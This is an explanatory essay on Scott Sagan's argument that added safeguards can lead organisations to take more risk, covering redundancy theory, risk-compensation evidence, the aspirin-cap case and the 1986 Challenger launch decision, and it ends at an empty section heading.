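# Sagan's overcompensation argument: when added safeguards lead nuclear organisations, and reviewers of AI, to take more risk

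## What is Sagan's overcompensation argument, and where does it come from?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, studies how organisations handle nuclear weapons and other hazardous technology. Much of that technology relies for its safety on what engineers call redundancy, which means having more than one device, person or procedure able to do the same safety task, so that all must fail before the system does. Examples include a second engine, a second guard, or a second officer who has to agree before anything happens. Sagan argues that redundancy can backfire, and he calls one way this happens overcompensation. It occurs when the people in charge believe a backup has made the system safer and so start to use the system in more dangerous ways, which offsets some or all of the added protection.

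An everyday example of overcompensation is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. The brakes work as promised, but the driver may be no safer than before.

### Why engineers trust backups

The mathematical argument for redundancy is that if each of *n* independent safeguards fails with probability *p*, they all fail together with probability *p*ⁿ. Jonathan Bendor illustrated this in his book *Parallel Systems*, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. His example is a car whose brake circuit fails one time in ten. Adding a second, equally unreliable circuit that can stop the car alone reduces the chance of having no brakes to 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. A third reduces it to 1/1,000.

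In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to get a reliable whole from unreliable parts while thinking about computers made of thousands of failure-prone vacuum tubes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, follows the idea into aviation and argues that it gave engineers a way to prove safety as well as to build it. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and no laboratory can run a test long enough to show that. Engineers can show it instead by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two such parts each fail with probability 0.0001 over some period, both will fail with probability 0.00000001.

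All of this assumes that failures are independent. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, one after another. They restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. Downer recounts that, until then, the aviation industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument.

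The formula also has a less obvious condition. Somebody measured or estimated *p* under particular conditions, such as a certain speed, load and range of temperatures. The answer holds for the real system only if people keep using the system under those conditions after they add the backup. Overcompensation occurs when they respond to the backup by running the system under riskier conditions.

### Perrow and the high reliability theorists

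Sagan came to the subject through a dispute among organisation theorists over whether anyone can run very hazardous technology safely for long. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist, took the pessimistic side in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system will have serious accidents, whatever precautions people take, if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if separate small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part reaches the others before operators have time to understand it. Perrow's view is called normal accident theory because these accidents, even if rare, follow from how the system is built.

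He learned from Three Mile Island how backups can fail in such a system. When the ordinary cooling pumps stopped, two emergency pumps started as designed, but both were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the two indicator lights that might have revealed this. According to a review of *Normal Accidents*, eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.

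Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others answered Perrow by studying organisations that had gone a long time with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their position, high reliability theory, holds that well-designed organisations can run hazardous technologies this safely, partly through redundancy. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's fair summary of their shared assumption: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". It also lists the conditions these researchers thought necessary. Leaders have to put safety first, the people closest to a problem need the authority to act on it, and the organisation must train constantly, learn from near misses and have several independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting.

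The two schools disagree about backups in particular. La Porte and Roberts see redundancy as one of the things that make an organisation reliable, while Perrow thought it added complexity and so gave failures new ways to combine. Perrow also remarked in 1984 that safety devices often just let those in charge run a system faster or in worse conditions. This is the core of the overcompensation argument, which Sagan named some twenty years later.

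Downer also cites Perrow's psychological version of the argument, the suggestion that people may have a "risk homeostasis", in which they get used to a certain level of risk and take more from one source when another shrinks. This belongs to a wider literature on risk compensation, the idea that people respond to protection by behaving less cautiously. The homeostasis version needs evidence that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at the level they are used to, which is a strong claim about human beings. The remark about those in charge needs evidence only that managers want more output and have been holding back for fear of an accident. Sagan's argument is closer to that remark, since he starts from organisations that face pressure both to produce and to be safe.

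Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept this point about redundancy but not normal accident theory as a whole. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they find Perrow's categories too vague to predict which industries will have accidents, and they fault the high reliability researchers for relying on the same loose definitions. They agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity and "encourages risk taking", but they object that he treated it as if it were the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can often remove the hazard instead. The overcompensation argument can therefore be right even if normal accident theory is wrong that accidents are inevitable.

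### From *The Limits of Safety* to the 2004 article

Sagan's first major text on the subject is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which he tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He worked through formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls unknown to the public. The book covers the Cuban missile crisis at length, and a chapter on redundancy uses the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, as its case study. His conclusion was closer to Perrow's view. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the record, and Leveson and colleagues observe that one could take the same near misses as evidence of luck or of a robust system that caught its errors in time.

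Sagan's 1993 book contains an early form of the overcompensation argument. Where he compares the two schools, he lists normal accident theory's objections to redundancy, including that it encourages risk-taking and makes systems more complex and opaque. At that point the idea is part of his summary of Perrow's side. He did not stress it when he presented the research, either. In a conference abstract under the book's title, *Limits of safety* (1995), he left out riskier behaviour and named three other conditions that limit safety: redundant devices that produce hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling, and parochial interests that stop people learning from accidents.

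The name and the developed argument come from Sagan (2004), *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Sagan was responding to events after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities and experts urged Congress to add more guards and patrols. He thought this appealed to officials because they need to show that they are doing something after a disaster, but he warned that adding people, the simplest response, can raise the risk it is meant to lower. A library summary of the article credits Sagan with developing normal accident theory through "new arguments" about redundancy and names three, including overcompensation.

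Sagan did not conclude that nuclear sites should have fewer guards. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one of several published replies, Bunn (2004) read the article as a warning and noted that Sagan acknowledged more guards might still bring a large benefit. The article's main example of overcompensation is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers, on Sagan's reading, trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. A claim that nuclear commanders overcompensate in the same way would need its own evidence, though readers who know Sagan as a historian of nuclear accidents could easily assume he had shown it.

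Sagan returned to the theme in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents. He wrote that each added precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators "a false sense of confidence". Overcompensation requires this false confidence, but the operators must also act on it by doing something more dangerous.

### The three ways redundancy backfires

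The 2004 article gives three mechanisms. The first is common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Sagan's example is the number of engines on an airliner. An extra engine helps if the others stop, but it is also one more engine that might explode or catch fire and take the rest of the aircraft with it. Downer gives a version with invented numbers. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and a single working engine is enough to fly on. Write *c* for the share of failures that are destructive. The chance of losing an aircraft with *n* engines is then

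1 − (1 − *pc*)ⁿ + (*p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

where the part before the plus sign is the chance that at least one engine destroys the aircraft, and the part after it is the chance that all of them stop without doing so. With one engine this comes to 10 per cent. With two it is 2.8 per cent, and with four it goes back up to 3.9 per cent.

Sagan assumed a much higher destructive share, 40 per cent. At that share, two engines in Downer's example are still safer than one, with a risk of 8.2 per cent, but three are less safe than one, with a risk of 11.5 per cent. The real figures are nothing like these, but the trade-off is real. Sagan and Downer both report that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

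Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which a person does their own check less carefully because they expect others to make up for it. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan blames a "translation problem" for the neglect of shirking in technical work on reliability. The theory was developed for machine parts, which are unaware of each other and so can't shirk, and people then applied it to guards and inspectors, who know they have colleagues. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, connects shirking to the bystander effect. Someone who sees an emergency in a crowd is less likely to help than someone who sees it alone, because anybody else could help. People in a crowd can also see that nobody else seems worried and decide that nothing is wrong.

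Strong enough shirking can quickly cancel the benefit of adding guards. Bunn describes the model in Sagan's article, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn objected that no public data showed how strong the effect is.

Sagan gives a nuclear example of shirking in his American Scholar review. In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, and the pilots flew them to Louisiana thinking they were conventional. Several people were responsible for checking the missiles, but Sagan writes that nobody double-checked them because everyone assumed someone else would. The flight went ahead as a routine ferry trip, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone chose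 a riskier kind of flight because the checks existed, so the case isn't an example of overcompensation.

Overcompensation is the third mechanism. Sagan writes that extra safeguards can encourage people "to increase production in dangerous ways", and his examples are driving faster, flying higher and producing more nuclear energy. The other two mechanisms make the safeguards less reliable than they seem, whereas overcompensation changes how people behave when they rely on them. Take Bendor's car with its three brake circuits. If one leak can drain all three, the circuits were never independent and the true chance of losing the brakes is higher than 1/1,000. That is a common-mode failure. If each of three mechanics skimps on the inspection because two others will also look at the car, each circuit's chance of failure rises above one in ten, which is shirking. Overcompensation can happen even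 when the circuits are independent and the mechanics are careful. The driver, who has heard about the three circuits, takes a mountain road at a speed she would never have tried before. The chance of brake failure can still be 1/1,000, so an inspector who examined only the brakes would find nothing wrong, but she now needs more from the brakes and a failure would be more dangerous.

These categories sometimes overlap. Overcompensation can cause a common-mode failure if the more dangerous activity pushes the safeguards outside the conditions they were tested in, as when cold stiffened both of *Challenger*'s seals. Sagan's other everyday example is also hard to classify. He cites research showing that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Leaving a bottle out looks more like dropping a precaution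 than taking up a riskier activity. Sagan presumably calls it overcompensation because the parents were relying on a device rather than on another person.

The aspirin case also goes further than Sagan's general statement of the argument, where he says only that riskier behaviour could reduce or even eliminate the expected gain in safety. For the caps to have left children worse off, the parents' carelessness must have done more harm than the caps prevented.

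## When does an added safeguard lead to more risk rather than less?

Overcompensation starts when an organisation adds a safeguard and the people in charge conclude that a disaster has become less likely. They are under pressure to produce more, and fear of an accident had been holding them back, so they use the added safety margin to run the system more often, faster or in worse conditions. The system then meets more hazards, but each is less likely to cause an accident. Accidents rise only if the first change outweighs the second.

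This process can stop at any step. A driver who doesn't know that her car has a safety feature can't drive faster because of it. A factory manager who already makes as much as he can sell has no reason to raise output when he gets a better alarm.

The extra activity can also cancel out an older safeguard. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004), a short commentary on Sagan's article, gives the example of a machine with a second limit detector. Operators who used to stop at the first limit become willing to run past it because they expect the backup to catch any problem. In practice they again have only one safeguard, and they now work closer to the point where the machine fails.

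### The break-even condition

The trade-off can be written as a formula:

expected accidents = exposure × chance that a hazard gets past the safeguards

Exposure means the number of hazards the system meets in a given period. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the chance that a hazard causes an accident to a fraction *r* of its old value, and people respond by multiplying exposure by *g*. The number of accidents is then multiplied by *g* × *r*, so it rises if *g* is greater than 1/*r*.

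A weak safeguard therefore has a low break-even point. If it stops only a tenth of the hazards that used to get through, *r* is 0.9, and an 11 per cent rise in exposure cancels the benefit. A strong safeguard has a much higher one. PrEP, a course of antiviral drugs that people take to avoid catching HIV, is more than 99 per cent effective according to *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study of the drugs, so *r* is below 0.01. A user's exposure to HIV would have to grow more than a hundredfold to cancel the benefit.

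However, *r* differs from one hazard to another. PrEP gives no protection against chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis, so for those infections *r* is 1 and any extra exposure increases the risk. According to the Danish study, condom use has fallen and these infections have become more common since PrEP arrived, but nobody has established whether the drugs are the cause.

The same quantities give a measure of the offset, meaning the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that people lose through riskier behaviour. If nobody changed their behaviour, the safeguard would remove a share 1 − *r* of the old accidents. The extra exposure puts back *r*(*g* − 1) of them. So

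offset = *r*(*g* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

If extra risk-taking offsets only part of a safeguard's benefit, people are still safer than they were. If it offsets 100 per cent of the benefit, accidents are as frequent as before, and above 100 per cent they are more frequent.

Writers use "risk compensation" for different parts of this scale. *Questioning risk compensation* uses the term only for a full offset, in which riskier behaviour cancels the whole reduction in risk. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) point out in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* that others apply it to any change in risky behaviour. Two researchers can therefore agree about the data but disagree about whether risk compensation happened.

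The formula counts all accidents equally, but a crash at high speed does more harm than one at low speed, so total harm can rise before the number of accidents does. The formula also leaves out the possibility that harsher conditions weaken the safeguard itself, as the cold did to *Challenger*'s seals, which would make *r* larger.

### Misjudged independence

Suppose an organisation faces 100 hazards a year and has one check, which misses 10 per cent of them, so 10 get through. Managers add a second check, which also misses 10 per cent when they test it alone. They multiply the two figures and conclude that only 1 per cent of hazards will get past both. But the checks tend to miss the same hazards, so 5 per cent get past both.

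If the managers change nothing else, the new check is less effective than they expected but still useful, since 5 hazards get through instead of 10. But they believe they have a large safety margin, so they raise exposure fivefold, to 500 hazards. They expect 1 per cent of these to get through, which is 5, or half the old number. In fact 5 per cent get through, which is 25.

| Exposure compared with before | Hazards met | Managers expect to get through | Actually get through | Offset |
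|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 150 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 2 times | 200 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 times | 500 | 5 | 25 | 400% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 900% |

The managers thought they could expand tenfold before they lost the benefit of the new check, but doubling was enough to cancel it. If they expanded more than twofold but less than tenfold, they would believe the organisation was safer than before when it was more dangerous.

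They set *r* at 10 per cent, the rate at which the new check misses hazards in general. It should have been the rate at which the new check misses hazards that the old one has already missed. Those hazards are more likely than average to be hard to see, and in this example the new check misses half of them.

A small shared blind spot can produce this result. It happens if both checks are blind to the same 4.7 per cent or so of hazards and each independently misses about 5.6 per cent of the rest. Adding layers makes the problem worse. A third check of the same kind would lower the share of hazards getting through only from 5 per cent to about 4.7 per cent, but the managers, multiplying three miss rates of 10 per cent, would expect 0.1 per cent. They would think they had room for another tenfold expansion, when growth of about 6 per cent would cancel the third check's benefit.

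In an extract that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan warns that components independent in theory or by design may not be independent in fact. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides the related failures that make redundancy less effective into two types. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's. In the other type, something outside the system causes both. Testing each safeguard separately can easily miss either type, because each involves more than one safeguard.

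### When trading safety for output is a mistake

Someone who judges a safeguard correctly may still give up some or all of the added safety without making an error. The driver who gets better brakes and drives faster arrives sooner. If she knows how much the brakes help, she has traded some safety for time and may be better off than at her old speed. An informed person may even knowingly take on more risk than the safeguard removes. A climber who would never attempt a cliff without a rope is in more danger climbing with one than staying on the ground, but she may think the climb is worth it.

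So a rise in accidents doesn't by itself prove that anyone overcompensated by mistake. Sagan is concerned with increases in risk that nobody wanted. The abstract of *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes efforts to improve security that "inadvertently backfire". The managers in the example fit this description. They wanted both to expand and to have fewer accidents, and would presumably have expanded less if they had known that 25 hazards would get through.

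Even people who understand a safeguard accurately can increase the total harm if some of it falls on others. A seat belt protects a driver but not the pedestrian she might hit. A driver who knows exactly how well her belt works may still speed up enough that total injuries rise, because the injuries she worries about most have become less likely. Economists call a related problem moral hazard, where someone takes more risk because another party will bear the losses. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, covers it alongside risk compensation in a review of how drivers adapt. Managers can face the same incentive as the driver if they get the credit for higher output and an accident would mostly hurt the neighbours.

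Mistaken beliefs can also last a long time if disasters are rare. Suppose that, in the example, one in every thousand hazards that get through causes a disaster. The organisation used to have one disaster a century on average. After the fivefold expansion, the managers expect one every two hundred years, but the true rate is one every forty. There is still a 60 per cent chance that twenty years will pass without a disaster. The managers could easily take those quiet years as proof that the second check works, and expand again.

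Sagan says one reason organisations don't know when to stop adding safety devices is that the probabilities of exceedingly rare events are hard to predict. Norman adds that people often treat a very unlikely event as one that can't happen, or that happens only to others. He describes a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the chance was one in a million. Norman replies that one in a million isn't nearly good enough when there are some seven million flights a year.

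The managers could correct their belief much sooner by counting near misses. If twenty-five hazards got through in a year instead of five, anyone who kept a record would see the problem within a year or two, long before a disaster. This requires that someone notice the hazards that got through harmlessly and that managers cut back when they hear about them. Ghaffarzadegan included this kind of correction in his simulation of guard forces, where administrators use risky facilities less once they perceive a gap in security.

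### How large are the offsets that researchers find?

The best-known claim that riskier behaviour can fully offset a safeguard comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1975 he evaluated 29 motor vehicle safety standards that the US government had issued in 1968, covering features such as seat belts. He treated safety as a good that people can trade for other goods, and reasoned that drivers of safer cars would trade some of the added safety for "driving intensity", which includes driving faster. He concluded that the standards had no overall effect on road deaths. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper that traces the idea of risk compensation from cars to HIV prevention, says that later research proved his results wrong.

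Peltzman's reasoning can be right even though his estimate failed, because people who trade safety for speed may give up any amount of it. Under the psychologist Gerald Wilde's more specific theory of risk homeostasis, people take more risk until the level they perceive returns to the one they prefer. People who did this and judged risks accurately would always offset the full benefit of a safeguard.

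But Wilde's theory concerns perceived risk, and *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* stresses that this need not match the objective chance of harm. The difference matters when people misjudge a safeguard. If they overrate it, homeostasis always leads to more accidents than before. If the managers in the example followed Wilde's theory exactly, they would expand tenfold to bring the number of failures they expected back to 10, but 50 hazards would get through. Accidents would grow fivefold because the managers had overrated the new check by a factor of five.

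The evidence on ordinary safety devices mostly suggests that extra risk-taking offsets only part of their benefit, or none of it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a field study from the covid-19 pandemic, found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but the researchers describe the compensation as "at best partial". Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau were sceptical that masks would make people careless about other precautions. In the University of Cambridge's summary of their article, Marteau calls the idea of risk compensation a greater threat to public health than the behaviour itself, because the idea can delay useful measures.

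The research on helmets reviewed in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of police records in Israel, is more mixed. One study found that wearing a helmet had no effect on cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not. Cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't. That last result is weak evidence of compensation because, as Mantzari and colleagues mention, a cyclist may put on a helmet in order to ride fast. A meta-analysis of injuries found that helmets benefited cyclists overall, with limited evidence of any negative effect.

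Electronic stability control helps a driver keep control of a skidding car. In their *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (2024), af Wåhlberg and Dorn found large average reductions in crashes, in line with earlier meta-analyses. Crash records already include the effects of whatever drivers did in response to the system, so if these figures are right, drivers have not cancelled its benefit by taking more risk. But the results varied widely between studies, and the researchers could not draw firm conclusions about the mechanisms.

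This makes the size of the offset hard to estimate. Crash statistics give a rough value for *g* × *r*, but calculating the offset also requires *r*, the effect the device would have had if nobody had driven differently. A system that halves crashes may have been twice as effective on a test track, or it may have had no effect on how people drove.

Induced exposure, a common method in this field, adds a further problem. It compares crashes that stability control should prevent, such as skids, with crashes it shouldn't affect, and uses the latter to estimate how much the cars were on the road. If drivers with the system became more reckless in general, both types of crash would rise, so the comparison would hide some of the compensation and make the system look better than it is.

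These studies are mostly about individuals, who can increase their exposure only so much. Even with better brakes, a driver can't get to work five times as fast. An organisation can sometimes decide to run five times as many operations, or to approve a type of operation it used to forbid, in a single decision. The small offsets among cyclists and drivers therefore don't rule out large ones among organisations, but they aren't evidence for them either.

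### The aspirin caps

Sagan's aspirin example would be unusual in this literature because the added risk would outweigh the safeguard's benefit, rather than only offsetting it. His claim probably goes back to the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who first published the finding in 1984 and included it in a wider study of product regulation the next year. The US government required protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines from 1972. Viscusi found no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning, but a sharp upward shift in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general. He thought parents had become less cautious in general, which put children at risk from products without safety caps.

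This differs from Sagan's version because, on Viscusi's figures, the increase in poisonings came from medicines for which *r* was 1, where any extra carelessness only added risk, as with PrEP and syphilis. For aspirin, the product the caps protected, extra carelessness at most roughly cancelled the caps' benefit, so the caps did not cause more poisonings.

Viscusi also gave two reasons why the caps might fail. Parents might leave bottles within reach because they thought the caps were childproof, which is overcompensation. Or they might leave the caps off because they were a nuisance to open, which involves no false sense of safety. Norman treats this second behaviour as a separate problem from Sagan's three, and gives the example of dedicated workers who prop open locked doors with waste baskets to get on with their jobs.

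The design of the caps could also be at fault. Before the rules came in, manufacturers had put friction caps on children's aspirin, and deaths went on rising. Many children who couldn't open these caps by hand could open them with their teeth. Deaths began to fall after manufacturers adopted other designs, including press-and-turn caps. Someone who saw only the early figures could have blamed careless parents when the design was partly at fault.

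Later evidence on deaths is more favourable to the caps. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which is responsible for the rules, estimated in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the packaging had saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription medicines since the early 1970s. For comparison, the agency's *National Poison Prevention Week* statement (1993) reports that 55 children under five died from medicines or household chemicals in 1989.

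Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, later studied prescription drugs alone and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), he credited the caps with cutting annual child deaths from swallowing these drugs by 45 per cent and saving about 460 lives since 1974.

The raw figures for aspirin look even better, but the caps don't explain all of the improvement. Between 1972 and 1975, aspirin ingestions among children under five fell by 41 per cent and deaths by 63 per cent. At almost the same time as the caps were introduced, manufacturers began to limit bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets, so a child who opened one had less to swallow. The CPSC staff tried to account for other causes like this by allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and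 for changes in how much of each medicine people used, and still found that death rates had declined.

The agency was evaluating its own rules. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, had found no clear evidence that its regulations as a whole made products safer, and he thought any benefit was too small to estimate reliably. Viscusi looked at how often children were poisoned, while the agency and Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down might prevent a fatal dose without preventing the poisoning.

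Even so, the death figures are hard to reconcile with Sagan's claim that the caps made things worse. If parents became so careless with capped bottles that more children were poisoned, one would expect deaths from those medicines to rise, or at least not to fall faster than accidental deaths in general. Viscusi's claim about other products is harder to dismiss, because the estimates of 700 and 460 lives cover only aspirin and prescription medicines. They leave out any child who died from an uncapped painkiller that a less cautious parent had left within reach.

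## Was the Challenger launch a case of overcompensation?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Sagan thinks the managers overruled them because they trusted the second seal.

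The best check on his reading is the report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Its members questioned nearly everyone involved within months of the launch.

### The joint and its two seals

Workers at the launch site assembled each booster by stacking four steel segments filled with solid fuel. The bottom lip of each segment fitted into a slot at the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to keep the gas in. The primary O-ring was supposed to seal the joint, and the secondary was there in case the primary failed. Putty on the inner side protected both from the heat.

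The O-rings needed pressure to seal. At ignition, the gas pushed against the putty, which compressed the air behind it and forced the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts. The ring had to seal quickly, because the same pressure also bent the steel and widened the gap, an effect engineers called joint rotation. The gap took about 600 milliseconds to open fully.

The backup could therefore help only if the primary failed early. In August 1985, Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told NASA that the backup would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. It was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and unlikely to seal after that.

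Cold made both rings slower to spring back into shape. Thiokol had tested this early in 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. On the morning of the launch, the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F (−2°C).

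The cold slowed the primary O-ring, which used up the time in which the secondary could seal the joint, and it made the secondary less able to follow the moving steel. The Commission also found that water in the joint could have frozen and pushed the secondary out of position, as about seven inches of rain had fallen on *Challenger* at the launch pad.

The second ring also created physical problems unrelated to anyone's confidence in it. The Air Force's Titan III rocket, on which Thiokol based its design, had one O-ring in each joint. Thiokol lengthened the lip of the joint to make room for two, and the longer lip bent more easily under pressure. Having two rings also let engineers check the seals by pumping air into the space between them, but the air could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the primary ring. One flight in seven had damage or leakage at these joints when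 the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, and more than half did after NASA raised it to 200.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F overnight. At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers and managers in Utah began a teleconference with NASA staff at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

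Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, presented the main concern. On the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past a primary ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Boisjoly argued that greater cold would slow the primary ring further, until the secondary ring might not be able to seal either. He told the Commission that this was "the bottom line" of the engineers' presentation up to then. When asked to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

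Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

Two Marshall officials objected. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, said the data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a deputy director, said he was appalled by the recommendation, although he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. Hardy also said that the secondary ring was in position to seal if gas got past the primary, and Sagan's account depends on this point. According to Mulloy and Hardy, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, asked Kilminster to consider it, but McDonald continued to argue for a delay.

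Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

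The four managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, agreed on two reasons to launch. One was that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal. The other was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. At about 11 o'clock Kilminster read out Thiokol's new recommendation to launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

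### Production pressure

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". The company had reason to worry about losing that customer, because Boisjoly had warned in a July 1985 memorandum that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol didn't solve the O-ring problem in time. NASA had already called off a launch on 27 January 1986 because of high winds.

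People at Kennedy remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. He told the Commission he might have used some of those words. He said he meant that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that it might keep the shuttle on the ground until spring. Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him.

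In the extracts from his 2004 article that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan says the Commission's underlying theme was that high-ranking officials deliberately stretched the safety rules because of political pressure. He objects that everyone involved knew cold could make an O-ring less resilient, and that they raised and analysed the danger the night before the launch under NASA's existing rules.

This is a good objection to the idea that managers hid a danger or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. But the Commission did not conclude that top managers had knowingly gambled. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials responsible for the launch, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections, and the Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts.

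Sagan's objection is also weaker against a milder version of the pressure account, in which a supplier who badly wants to please a customer may find the customer's arguments more convincing than he otherwise would, without deciding to accept more danger. Lund's testimony fits this version. He said Thiokol normally had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

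Overcompensation doesn't compete with this milder account, because it too requires some pressure to launch.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA and Thiokol had undergone a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept as normal something they would once have treated as a fault. In her view the managers were following the rules, not breaking them under pressure, but under those rules and their engineering culture, a dangerous joint had come to count as an acceptable risk.

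The history of the O-rings fits this well. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. After more damage in early 1984, NASA accepted Thiokol's calculation that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. This left a margin of about five per cent. In April 1985 a primary ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, yet the flights continued. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this decision-making to "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe return made people think the next flight was less risky.

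Vaughan's account also explains why the engineers lost the argument. Their data were weak by the usual standards. Their charts included only flights with ring damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared these with the flights without damage. When the Commission later did so, the link became obvious. These joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

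Sagan objects that Vaughan doesn't adequately explain why people followed the rules that night. He asks why they didn't demand more time to gather data, protest the decision, or press harder to wait until the afternoon, when forecasters expected warmer weather.

In a first, smaller teleconference at 5:45, Thiokol had recommended that NASA delay the launch until noon or the afternoon. Boisjoly and Thompson protested until they saw it was useless, and Boisjoly said he had been trying since October to get better data on the rings' resilience. Boisjoly stopped because he believed that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Vaughan can reply that this belief was one of the rules, and that employees need no special reason to obey a rule they think legitimate.

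The burden of proof is harder for Vaughan to explain. Lund and Boisjoly both said that NASA normally made a contractor prove that a launch was safe, but that on this night Thiokol had to prove that it was unsafe. That sounds like a departure from the rules. Vaughan could answer that NASA had accepted the joint for flight after flight, so Thiokol was asking for a change and had to produce the data for it. The testimony is consistent with both descriptions.

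Sagan's own explanation raises a similar question about why anyone still trusted the secondary O-ring, since NASA had officially stopped counting on it three years before the launch.

### When NASA stopped calling the joint redundant

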